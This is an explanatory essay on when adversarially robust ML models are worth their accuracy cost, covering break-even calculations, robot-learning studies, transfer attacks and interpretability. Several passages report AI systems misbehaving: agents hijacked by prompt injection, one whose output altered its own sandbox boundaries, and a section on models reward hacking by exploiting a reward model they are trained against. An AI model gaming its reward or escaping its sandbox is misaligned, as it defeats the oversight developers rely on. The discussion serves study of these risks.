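Suppose a service makes a million predictions. An ordinary error costs $1, and one of the million inputs is an attack that would cost $1 million if it succeeded. The average CIFAR-10 robust model adds about 76,000 ordinary errors, which cost $76,000. It also has a 53.4% chance of stopping the attack, which saves $534,000 on average. The net saving from using the robust model is therefore about $458,000 on average.

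If one input in a million is an attack, the robust model is worth using when an attack does more than about 142,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If attacks are ten times rarer, that threshold is ten times higher.

A ratio of 142,000 is plausible for a model that approves large payments, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

### Why a clean record proves little

If an attack causes a million times the loss of an ordinary error, the break-even attack rate is about one in seven million inputs. At that rate, a service that makes 10,000 predictions a day would be attacked about once every two years, and would have a 60% chance of recording no losses from attacks in any given year.

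To be 95% confident that the true attack rate is below break-even, the firm would need about 21 million predictions in a row without an attack. That would take almost six years, and the rate could easily change in the meantime.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that companies have reasons to make their systems partly robust but rarely prepare them for events outside past experience. One of its examples is the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. No one could have predicted the crash from average losses on earlier trading days.

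### When failures strike together

Ordinary errors mostly happen one at a time, so a company can budget for them, but an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it on every copy of the model.

Suppose 1,000 customers run the same model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million this year. The expected total loss is $1 million. If the losses are independent, there is almost no chance that ten customers lose money in the same year. If they all depend on whether someone finds one reusable attack, there is a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion loss. The break-even formula gives the same answer in both cases, but only the shared attack could bankrupt the supplier.

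Some attacks work on models from different developers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an opponent that its researchers trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Its strategy also worked against two other Go programs.

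### Ordinary errors can be disasters too

The million-input calculation assumes that an ordinary error never costs more than $1. If one ordinary error in 10,000 causes a $1 million disaster, the robust model's 76,000 extra errors would cause between seven and eight disasters on average, while the model could prevent at most one. The robust model is worth using only if fewer than about one in 142,000 ordinary errors is as costly as the attack.

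Robots are the best-studied case. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that follows its operator at a distance of about a metre. A neural network turns each laser scan into one of seven movements. The researchers specified a region of dangerous inputs, such as every scan with an object less than 20 cm ahead, and penalised the network's worst output anywhere in that region, rather than guarding against small changes to each training example. Their method can prove that the trained network never moves the robot forward in those situations.

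They trained networks at three levels of strictness. At level 1, the rule applies if three neighbouring laser readings are under 20 cm. At level 2 one short reading is enough, and level 3 covers still more scans. They then tested each network in seven scenarios, such as driving around boxes or along a narrow hallway:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
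| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Only the standard network completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive the robot forward when a large object was 10 cm away. The other three networks were immune to that attack.

Counting completed scenarios may make the safer networks look worse than they are, because a robot that stops counts as a failure just like one that hits something, even though getting stuck in a hallway is much less serious than driving into the operator.

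The robot also has a camera network that recognises the operator's gestures for switching it on and off. The researchers used ordinary adversarial training for this network. With a budget of 1/255, the robot wrongly switched on or off twice during the tests, the same as with standard training. With 2/255, it did so 18 times. Even without an attacker, an operator could be hurt if the robot misreads a "stop" gesture.

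*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested whether newer methods had solved the problem, training 456 models for three tasks. In one task, a network steers a simulated car using camera images. Most standard networks completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions without leaving the road, but no network trained to resist large perturbations could drive safely. Robust training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which the networks had not seen in training.

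The researchers conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the improvements from the newer methods by a factor of about ten. Their own gesture results are more encouraging. Compared with standard training, an advanced form of adversarial training raised a large vision transformer's accuracy from 85.9% to 88.9% on new images and from 20.8% to 89.7% under attack. The best network with standard training, a smaller transformer, still did better on ordinary images, at 94.1%. These figures come from small datasets and a fairly simple attack, but they suggest the loss of ordinary accuracy isn't inevitable in robotics.

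Both studies concern machines whose ordinary mistakes can injure someone, so they have little bearing on a fraud detector, whose ordinary mistakes might only delay a payment.

### How often does a determined attacker get through?

A robust model is worth less against disasters if the attacker can keep trying. If *R* is robust accuracy and each of *k* attempts is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

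$$1 - R^k$$

| Robust accuracy | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (average CIFAR-10 robust model) | 47% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 75% (roughly the best today) | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A model would need almost 98% robust accuracy to keep the chance of at least one successful attack below 10% over five attempts. Current training methods seem unlikely to get past about 90% on CIFAR-10, however much compute they use.

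This can reverse the result of the million-input calculation. If the one attacker gets five attempts, the average robust model has only a 4% chance of stopping all of them, so it prevents $44,000 of expected damage, less than the $76,000 its extra errors cost. One of the best robust models, with 74% robust accuracy, would prevent about $217,000 of expected damage and add between $17,000 and $58,000 in ordinary errors, depending on which standard model it replaces. It would still be worth using.

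Real attempts are not fully independent. If a model is equally weak or strong on every picture of an object, five pictures may give an attacker little more chance of success than one. But an attacker with a copy of the model can test thousands of inputs in private and send only one that works. Attackers can also choose the categories where the model is least robust. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the robust model failed on 83% of attacked cat images and 34% of attacked car images.

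A firm can often do more by limiting the damage. If a person must approve every payment above $10,000, the model alone can't lose $1 million in one payment. Eykholt and colleagues argue that several imperfect layers of defence can hamper an attacker at each stage and give the defender time to react.

Limits of this kind are harder to enforce on AI agents. In Poireault (2026), *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, the security researcher Ariel Fogel describes attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed. In other cases, an agent's own output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain it. Fogel still recommends limiting what a hijacked agent can do, with monitoring that works as fast as the agent.

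### When should a firm prepare for future attackers?

Song (2023) notes in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* that attackers tend to follow new technology. An attack becomes worthwhile when it gets cheaper or when the model controls something more valuable. Both are happening with AI agents. Fogel points out that a successful prompt injection used to produce only a bad answer, but can now set off a chain of real actions.

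Suppose attacks make up 0.01% of a model's inputs today and the rate doubles every year. With the average CIFAR-10 robust model and a cost ratio of 100, the break-even rate is 0.14%, which is 14 times higher. If the rate grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches break-even after

$$t = \frac{\log(0.14 / 0.01)}{\log g}$$

years. For *g* = 2 that is 3.8 years. The answer is sensitive to both the growth rate and the cost ratio:

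| Growth of the attack rate | Attack error costs 100 times as much | Attack error costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 6.5 years | 12.2 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.8 years | 7.1 years |
| Quadruples every year | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |

Nobody has good figures for how fast attacks are growing. Google's count of malicious instructions on web pages rose by 32% in three months, which would triple the number in a year if it continued. But that is a single comparison, and Google counted instructions on web pages, not attacks on a particular model.

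A firm can lose money by switching to a robust model too early or too late. Suppose a service makes 10,000 predictions a day, each ordinary error costs $1, and the attack rate doubles every year. Switching today would cost about $680,000 more than switching at break-even, 3.8 years from now, because the robust model would make extra ordinary errors until then. Switching a year after break-even would cost about $120,000 more, two years after about $640,000, and three years after almost $2 million. If this forecast is right, the firm should wait, as long as it can notice the rise in attacks and replace the model within a year or so.

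When the firm should start therefore depends on how long it takes to retrofit the system. The firm can start in 2.8 years if replacing the model takes a year, but should start now if it takes four. A company that runs a small image classifier on its own servers can train a robust version within days and install it soon after testing, but a carmaker may need years to redesign and approve a system, and many of its older cars will stay on the road.

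Hendrycks and colleagues argue for starting early. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense that found that developers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early on. Their example of a late start is the internet. Its designers didn't plan for security, and decades of patches still haven't fully protected it. This is a good reason to make a model easy to replace, but a weaker reason to deploy a robust model today, since replacing a classifier need not change the rest of the system.

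They also argue that safety methods need to be tested over time, because even experts miss flaws. In the nineteenth century, a mathematician's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for years before someone found the error. Reviewers have also accepted many defences against adversarial examples that attackers later broke. A firm that expects to need robustness in four years could therefore train a robust version now and invite people to attack it, while keeping the standard model in service.

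### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defences

Breaking a new defence used to take an expert. In 2020, Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that nobody could automate the work of designing an adaptive attack. In 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* tested an AI agent that follows the same four steps as a human attacker. The agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in researchers' original code, which is messier. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. As attacks get easier, more people will find them worth trying.

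Defences are improving too, though unevenly. The extra compute needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell from 24% to about 1% in a year, but nobody has clearly beaten the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2024.

Falling defence costs favour waiting, because a firm that buys later gets a better model for less money. But they also lower the break-even attack rate, so the right moment to switch comes sooner. If the attack rate doubles every year and the accuracy gap halves every two years, the attack rate reaches break-even after about 2.5 years, compared with 3.8 if the gap stays constant. A firm should therefore update its estimates of both the accuracy gap and the attack rate.

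The case for waiting is weaker if the firm retrains its model every few months anyway. Using a robust version this year doesn't commit the firm to the same version next year, so by starting early it mainly loses ordinary accuracy in the meantime.

### When another AI system is the attacker

All of this assumes that attacks come from people. Some researchers worry more about AI systems that exploit one another. Developers often train a language model so that its answers get higher scores from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human ratings to predict how much people will like an answer.

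An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose a program generates 1,000 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution. The highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. With a million answers, that rises to about 4.9. Searching harder finds larger errors, and training is a far more efficient search than random sampling.

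An AI system that gets its goals from another model's scores might learn to do whatever that model overrates, including things people would not want. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) treats this as a problem of adversarial robustness. Every round of training is part of the search for overrated behavior, so no human attacker is necessary and the low attack rates on ordinary products are irrelevant. The attack rate is in effect close to 100%, far above the break-even rate in any of the image benchmarks.

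The FAR.AI article calls the model being trained the "main" system and the models that train or check it "helpers". It rates the risk by how able and how motivated the main system is to exploit its helper:

- The risk is high when the helper's score is what training tries to increase, as with a reward model.
- The risk is low to medium when the main system learns to imitate examples, since it gains little by fooling anything.
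- The risk is also low to medium when the helper only audits the finished system. Some pressure remains, for instance if the developer changes the training settings until the audit passes.

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The KataGo result supports them because a search found serious weaknesses in a system that is otherwise better than any human. The researchers chose Go partly because they expected such programs to be unusually hard to exploit. But a Go opponent is very different from a language model, and the result doesn't show how often real training leads to dangerous exploitation of a reward model.

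The risk probably grows as agents become more capable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward dangerously, and that this may be why the problem had received little attention.

Developers have alternatives to making the reward model fully robust. They can stop training before the search goes too far, or retrain the reward model on new human ratings of the answers that exploit it. Some methods learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes treating the reward as uncertain and training the system to do well under the worst of several plausible versions.

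FAR.AI's researchers also prefer methods that work even if the helpers are vulnerable, because many people have worked on robustness and made only modest progress. In 2023, they gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it never would. They would consider it solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if small failures remained.

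The strongest exception to the argument against robust models is a developer who trains one AI system against another's judgements, and so can't rely on attacks being rare. Relatively few organisations are in this position. A shop that uses a standard image classifier to sort its product photographs, for example, can still expect attacks to be rare.

### Will today's training stop tomorrow's attacks?

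A firm that trains a model to resist future attackers is assuming they will use the kind of attack the model trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues think research has focused too narrowly on tiny changes to an input. Someone who wants to get a film past a copyright filter, for instance, can rotate the picture. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* makes the same point about AI systems that search for another model's mistakes, since they can also make changes large enough to see.

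Protection can fail to carry over even between similar attacks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports tests of five detectors of fake images after adversarial training against one attack at a time. FGSM is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, and FPBA is a more recent attack. The figures give the range across the five detectors:

| Attack used in training | PGD success rate | FGSM success rate | FPBA success rate |
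|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3% or less | 7% to 43% | 11% to 38% |
| FGSM | 8% to 72% | 1.4% or less | 25% to 69% |

Training against a one-step attack fails to stop PGD, which is a known weakness of single-step training. But PGD is usually the stronger attack, so a model that resisted it should resist FGSM too. The detectors trained on PGD seem to have learned to recognise traces it leaves in an image instead of becoming robust to small changes in general. Training on a mixture of attacks helped, but some detectors remained more vulnerable than others.

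Language-model agents have a similar problem. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) compared agents trained against prompt injection with undefended agents, using 97 tasks and 1,000 adversarial prompts. The training made agents less competent, and simple attacks still succeeded at high rates. In some cases, the trained agents were less secure than the undefended ones.

This weakens the case for deploying a robust model years early. The firm would lose accuracy immediately, and the model might not have learned to resist the attacks the firm eventually faced. Knowing how to train and test robust models should stay useful longer than any one model.

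### Do robust models make other models easier to attack?

Robust training could also harm people who had no part in the decision to use it. An attacker who can't examine a target model can build adversarial examples on a substitute, called a surrogate. If the examples also fool the target, researchers say the attack transfers.

Several studies have found that robust models make good surrogates. According to *Everywhere Attack* (2025), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon showed in 2021 that attacking slightly robust surrogates is an efficient way to make a target give a particular wrong answer. One explanation, in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), is that these models respond more smoothly to changes in the input, so an attack on one relies less on that model's quirks.

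Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, therefore warn that widespread robust training could make everyone less safe. They trained 36 network designs for robustness and compared them with standard versions. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran a larger comparison, with nine attacks and 181 models, and got a different result. Both teams measured how accurate the target remained on altered ImageNet pictures, so lower figures mean a more successful attack:

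| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues, budget 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 32.9% | 42.6% |
| Robust | Standard | 26.6% | 67.6% |
| Standard | Robust | 48.1% | 70.0% |
| Robust | Robust | 13.2% | 67.4% |

Both teams found that robust surrogates work better than standard ones against robust targets, but their results differ for standard targets. There, the robust surrogate was more dangerous than the standard one with the larger budget and much less dangerous with the usual ImageNet budget. At the usual budget, a firm that keeps its standard model therefore faces little risk from other people's robust models.

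The budget probably explains much of the disagreement, although the teams also used different attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a budget of 16/255 exaggerates transfer, because such large changes can damage the picture enough to confuse almost any model. At that budget, attacks built with PGD on a robust transformer fooled standard classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for attacks built on a standard ResNet-50. At 4/255, attacks built on one robust classifier fooled another only 1.4% to 13.6% of the time.

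Other users of robust models bear more of the risk. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux and colleagues' best attack built on a standard surrogate raised a robust target's error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while their best attack built on a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2. Tests that use only standard surrogates therefore make robust models look safer than they are. The robust targets were still far better protected than the standard ones, whose error rate rose by as much as 92 points.

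A firm that deploys a robust model privately adds almost nothing to this danger. Attackers can already download dozens of robust models from RobustBench, and Fenaux and colleagues found that a surrogate's degree of robustness made little difference. In their game-theory analysis, keeping secret whether a model is robust reduced the attacker's success by at most about one percentage point.

Purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches a standard classifier, are a more serious case. Wang and colleagues built attacks using one fast purifier and tried them on eight others, with the same classifier behind each. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, these attacks succeeded 58% to 96% of the time, compared with 5% to 33% for ordinary attacks that ignored the purifier. If many firms adopt purifiers of this kind, an attacker who beats a public one may also beat most of the private ones, and the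 firms could suffer losses at the same time.

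## Does robust training produce better representations?

Robust training also changes which patterns a network learns to detect, which could make it worthwhile even if nobody ever attacks the model. Robust networks often do better than standard ones when reused on new tasks, and their inner workings are easier to inspect. But the largest gains on new tasks are on small, blurry pictures. Many of the other gains come from networks trained with perturbation budgets too small to stop an attacker, and the tests predate today's large pretrained networks.

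### Reusing a network's features

In an image classifier, the layers before the last one turn the picture into a list of numbers called features, which is the network's representation of the image. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The last layer scores each category with a different weighted sum of these features.

Transfer learning means reusing a representation on a new task. A firm with 2,000 labelled photographs has too few to train a large network from scratch, so it usually adapts one trained on ImageNet. It can freeze the network and train only a new last layer, which takes little compute, or continue training all the weights, which usually works better.

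Robust networks could plausibly transfer better or worse than standard ones. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) argues that a network trained to ignore changes that people ignore should learn features closer to the ones people use, instead of the fragile patterns that standard networks pick up. But robust networks are less accurate on ImageNet, and earlier research found that standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better.

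Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 image-classification tasks. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50 with standard training and at nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. For each task they compared the best standard network with the best robust one. In this table, each arrow runs from standard to robust:

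| Task | Frozen network | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% → 81.2% | 86.2% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% → 95.5% | 97.7% → 98.7% |
| Car models | 44.5% → 51.4% | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% → 44.2% | 86.2% → 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% → 69.3% | 88.6% → 89.1% |
| Scenes | 56.0% → 58.8% | 63.9% → 65.0% |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.0% → 92.5% | 94.9% → 95.7% |
| Bird species | 48.4% → 50.8% | 75.9% → 76.4% |
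| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.9% → 85.2% | 86.5% → 87.9% |
| Flowers | 91.8% → 92.1% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Pet breeds | 91.9% → 92.1% | 94.4% → 94.4% |
| Textures | 70.3% → 70.4% | 76.1% → 77.1% |

With a frozen network, the robust features gave higher accuracy on every task, by about five points on average, or by under three excluding the two CIFAR tasks. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the average gain shrank to 0.75 points. Small gains can still matter where accuracy is already high; on CIFAR-10, for example, the error rate fell from 2.3% to 1.3%.

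Robust networks were also better starting points for object detection, where a system draws a box around each object, and for segmentation, where it traces the outline. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from classification. On one detection benchmark, Salman and colleagues compared a single standard network with twelve robust ones and highlighted the best of the twelve, which would often come out ahead by luck. They avoided this problem in the classification tasks by choosing the budget in one set of runs and measuring accuracy in another. On a second detection benchmark, a standard network from another source scored 0.07 points higher than their best robust one.

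Researchers have disagreed about whether robust training improves accuracy on a new task. Salman and colleagues note that Shafahi and co-authors had found standard networks more accurate, while concurrent work by Utrera and co-authors reached conclusions similar to those of Salman's group.

### How much robustness do the gains need?

The best budget for CIFAR-10 was 3, but for most tasks it was at least ten times smaller. These are the results for a frozen ResNet-50, with its ImageNet accuracy in the first row:

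| Task | Standard | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original task) | 75.8% | 74.8% | 73.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 85.4% | 91.1% | 94.8% |
| Aircraft models | 37.3% | 38.8% | 41.6% | 39.3% |
| Bird species | 48.4% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Food | 65.5% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Pet breeds | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.6% | 82.5% |

At a budget of 3, the robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one on only three of the 12 tasks: the two CIFAR sets and aircraft. Spread evenly over the image, that budget is about 2/255 per pixel, half the usual limit for ImageNet. A budget of 0.1, spread the same way, is less than a tenth of the smallest brightness step that an ordinary image file can record. A firm that uses a network trained at that level for birds or pets is using robustness as a training trick and gets almost no protection against a real attacker.

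Salman and colleagues suggest that the best perturbation budget depends on how fine the relevant details are. If one pixel determines the right answer and robust training has taught the network to ignore changes of that size, the network can't learn the task. Ignoring fine detail does less harm when the task depends on overall shape.

To test this, they shrank every picture to 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a CIFAR image, and then enlarged it again. The frozen ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 now beat the standard one on all 12 tasks, often by a wide margin. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 78.9% on Caltech-101 and from 15.9% to 28.6% on aircraft. This result favors robust models for firms whose cameras produce small or blurry pictures, but it also means that the large gains on CIFAR are a poor guide to results on sharp ones.

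### Wider networks and a doubtful baseline

Salman and colleagues also report that as networks get wider, transfer accuracy levels off or falls for standard networks but keeps rising for robust ones. For robust networks trained at a budget of 3, accuracy on bird species rises from 37.1% for ResNet-50 to 38.2% at twice the width and 39.9% at four times.

The comparison with standard networks is less convincing, because the widest standard network looks like an outlier. With frozen features it gets 79.8% on CIFAR-10, while the same design trained with an attack budget of 0.01 gets 89.9%. That budget is less than a hundredth of a brightness step per pixel, and training with it changed the results of the other three designs by at most 2.5 points. An attack that small can hardly explain a ten-point jump, so the two versions of the widest network probably also differed in some other way.

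This affects the main result because many of the best robust scores come from the widest design. Without that design, the best robust network beats the best standard one by more than a point on only five of the 12 frozen-feature tasks (the two CIFAR sets, cars, aircraft and Caltech-101) and does slightly worse on flowers and scenes.

### Blur, fog and other natural changes

If robust features are better in general, they should also help with images degraded by bad weather or a poor camera. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, noise, snow and heavy compression. Standard training gave about 74.5% accuracy on the damaged images. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7% and lowered accuracy on undamaged images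 by less than two points. But the usual budget of 8/255 gave only 73.8% on the damaged images.

A small budget also reduced the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on damaged images from 16.6 to 10.8 percentage points.

Training that takes less compute did at least as well, however. When Kireev and colleagues added random noise to half of the training images, the network correctly classified 85.0% of the damaged images and 93.2% of the undamaged ones. This method has some advantage in the comparison, because noise is one of the kinds of damage in the test. Still, a firm worried about bad cameras should try it first, since it requires no attack steps.

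The benefit also nearly disappears on larger images. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy on damaged images from 47.5% to between 47.7% and 48.4%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training can make ImageNet networks much worse on damaged images, especially in fog or at low contrast. Kireev and colleagues attribute such results partly to earlier researchers using ready-made robust networks, which were trained on perturbations too large for this purpose.

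### Does the advantage survive modern pretraining?

Salman and colleagues' standard networks learned only from ImageNet's labeled images. Many developers now start from networks trained on far more images, either without labels (self-supervised learning) or by matching images to captions, as in OpenAI's CLIP. A fair test would repeat the 12 tasks with these networks and robust versions of them. The available evidence is less direct but mostly unfavorable to robust training.

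*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models on unusual viewpoints, sketches, artworks and other pictures unlike the training data. For a given model design, adversarial training lowered accuracy on most of these test sets, while pretraining on larger datasets or with self-supervised learning raised it significantly. The researchers found that robust networks relied more on shape, as people do, but the features they learned generalised poorly to real-world changes. Pretraining on more data also provides a better starting point for adversarial training, so the two can be combined.

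*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 image-text models, including six versions of CLIP that other researchers had made robust by further training. The robust versions averaged 34.2% accuracy on photographs that were hard for an older network to classify, and 31.6% on objects with a misleading written label stuck to them. Ordinary CLIP scored higher on both, and SigLIP2, a newer image-text model without adversarial training, did best overall.

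These robust versions of CLIP were trained adversarially only in a short final stage, which may have damaged features learned in the original training. A network trained adversarially on captioned images from the start might do better. But a developer choosing among the networks available today has more reason to look for broader pretraining than for robustness.

### Features that people can inspect

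The interpretability benefit has a firmer basis. Engstrom and colleagues started with one image, *x*₁, and changed it until its representation *R* matched that of a different image, *x*₂:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

With a standard ResNet-50, researchers could give an image nearly the same features as a completely different one while hardly changing the image itself. When they did this with a robust ResNet-50, the altered image came to look like the other image. A robust network's features therefore contain enough information to reconstruct roughly what an image shows. The reconstruction worked even for categories the network had never seen in training.

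Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that maximised a single feature. For a robust network, these images contained patterns a person could recognise, and each feature produced the same kind of pattern whatever image the search started from. For a standard network, the images mostly looked meaningless. Adding rules to make them smoother helped, but they were still hard to interpret. The same technique let the researchers add a chosen feature, such as stripes, to an existing photograph.

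A developer could use this to check whether a network recognises a product by its shape or by the shop in the background. But the evidence is mostly example pictures, and the network may not use a recognisable feature the way a person would.

### Do robust networks see more like people?

Several experiments suggest that robust networks have something in common with human and animal vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers used a robust network to design images and showed them to people or monkeys. The images changed what people reported seeing and altered the activity of neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex. Prince and co-authors (2026) found that robust networks gave stronger control over neurons than standard networks did.

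Adversarially trained networks also resemble human perception in how they represent video. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured how sharply a network's features change direction from one frame to the next. Earlier research had found that human perception follows a straighter path than the raw pixels do. All the adversarially trained classifiers had straighter paths than their standard counterparts, and most were straighter than the pixels. Self-supervised networks' paths were about as curved as those of their supervised counterparts, except for a self-supervised transformer, whose path was straighter than the standard version's.

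In the video test, the robust network's confidence in the right answer also fluctuated less from frame to frame, which would help a video-labeling service avoid flickering labels. The effect did not extend to networks that trace outlines or predict the next frame, which need features that follow every movement.

Reznik and colleagues then tested whether robust networks sort images into categories as people do. They paired four leading robust ImageNet classifiers in all six possible ways. For each pair, a search adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one classifier labeled the picture as, say, a lion and the other labeled it as a race car, both with high confidence. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each chose between the two categories for 168 of them, so ten people judged each image.

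Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to test it. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply unrecognisable. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

Images chosen to make two classifiers disagree are a severe test because at least one classifier must differ from any given person. Two good classifiers mostly label ordinary photographs correctly, whatever patterns they rely on. The search finds the exceptions, where those patterns lead them to different categories.

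The method also makes the 50% figure easy to misread. A person can agree with only one of the two classifiers, so their agreement rates must average 50%, as must those of all four together. Any single classifier's rate can still be well above or below 50%. The informative result is that none of the four came close to the 85.5% to 87.9% agreement that Reznik and colleagues' simulations gave for a classifier that shared people's categories.

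A less demanding test used 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. Their responses matched those of individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants' responses matched one another's 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement was 50%, so the models were a little over halfway between chance and the human level. Models with higher robust accuracy did not match participants' responses more often.

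The study compared only robust networks, so it doesn't show that they are less human-like than standard ones. Earlier work by Golan and co-authors on digits and CIFAR-10 found that when a robust and a standard network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Robust training seems to bring networks closer to human vision but still leave them far from it. The remaining gap is unsurprising, because the training controls a network's behaviour only on images close to real photographs, and Reznik and colleagues' images could be any distance from them.

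### Features that share space

Two recent accounts try to explain why robust networks are easier to interpret and why robustness is so hard to achieve. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features rarely interfere with each other.

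An attacker can make them do so. Suppose the feature for "cat" overlaps slightly with many others. If δ*ᵢ* is how far the attacker turns on feature *i*, and *oᵢ* is its overlap with "cat", the false signal for "cat" is

$$\sum_i \delta_i\, o_i$$

If 80 features each overlap by 0.05, turning each one on by 0.1 gives a false signal of 0.4, even though each change contributes only 0.005.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. When features appeared more rarely in the data, the networks packed more of them into the same space and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing. In one pair of networks, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard network as in the robust one.

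Nobody can measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the ResNet-18 networks that Salman and colleagues had released. Sparse autoencoders approximate a network's internal activity using a few features at a time. Their reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, as one would expect if those networks' features overlapped less. In a further test, PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last part of a network from 126 to 351.

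This is suggestive, but a robust network's activity might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changes, so they can't tell how much of the adversarial vulnerability superposition causes.

If they are right, the benefit to interpretability and the loss of accuracy have a common cause. A network that gives each feature more room is easier to interpret but has room for fewer features. That would fit the findings that robust networks gain from extra width and that those trained with large perturbation budgets do poorly on birds and pets, where small details matter. Sparse autoencoders also let researchers study a standard network without giving up its accuracy, which makes robust training less necessary for interpretation.

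### Too many images count as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the problem from the side of the inputs. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a category with over 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident that it sees, for example, a cat. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in:

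$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here λ*ⱼ* is the variance of the samples along direction *j*. If all the variation lies along one line, *d* is 1. If the variance is equal in every direction, *d* is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10).

The dimension *d* was about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs in one category. The volume of a set usually grows exponentially with its dimension, so the network accepts vastly more images as cats than people do, and most of them look like noise. The researchers call this "exponential misalignment". It would explain why attacks are so easy, because if the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it.

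Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust, which is still 25 times the figure for photographs. A few samples looked like a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the categories with the lowest dimensions.

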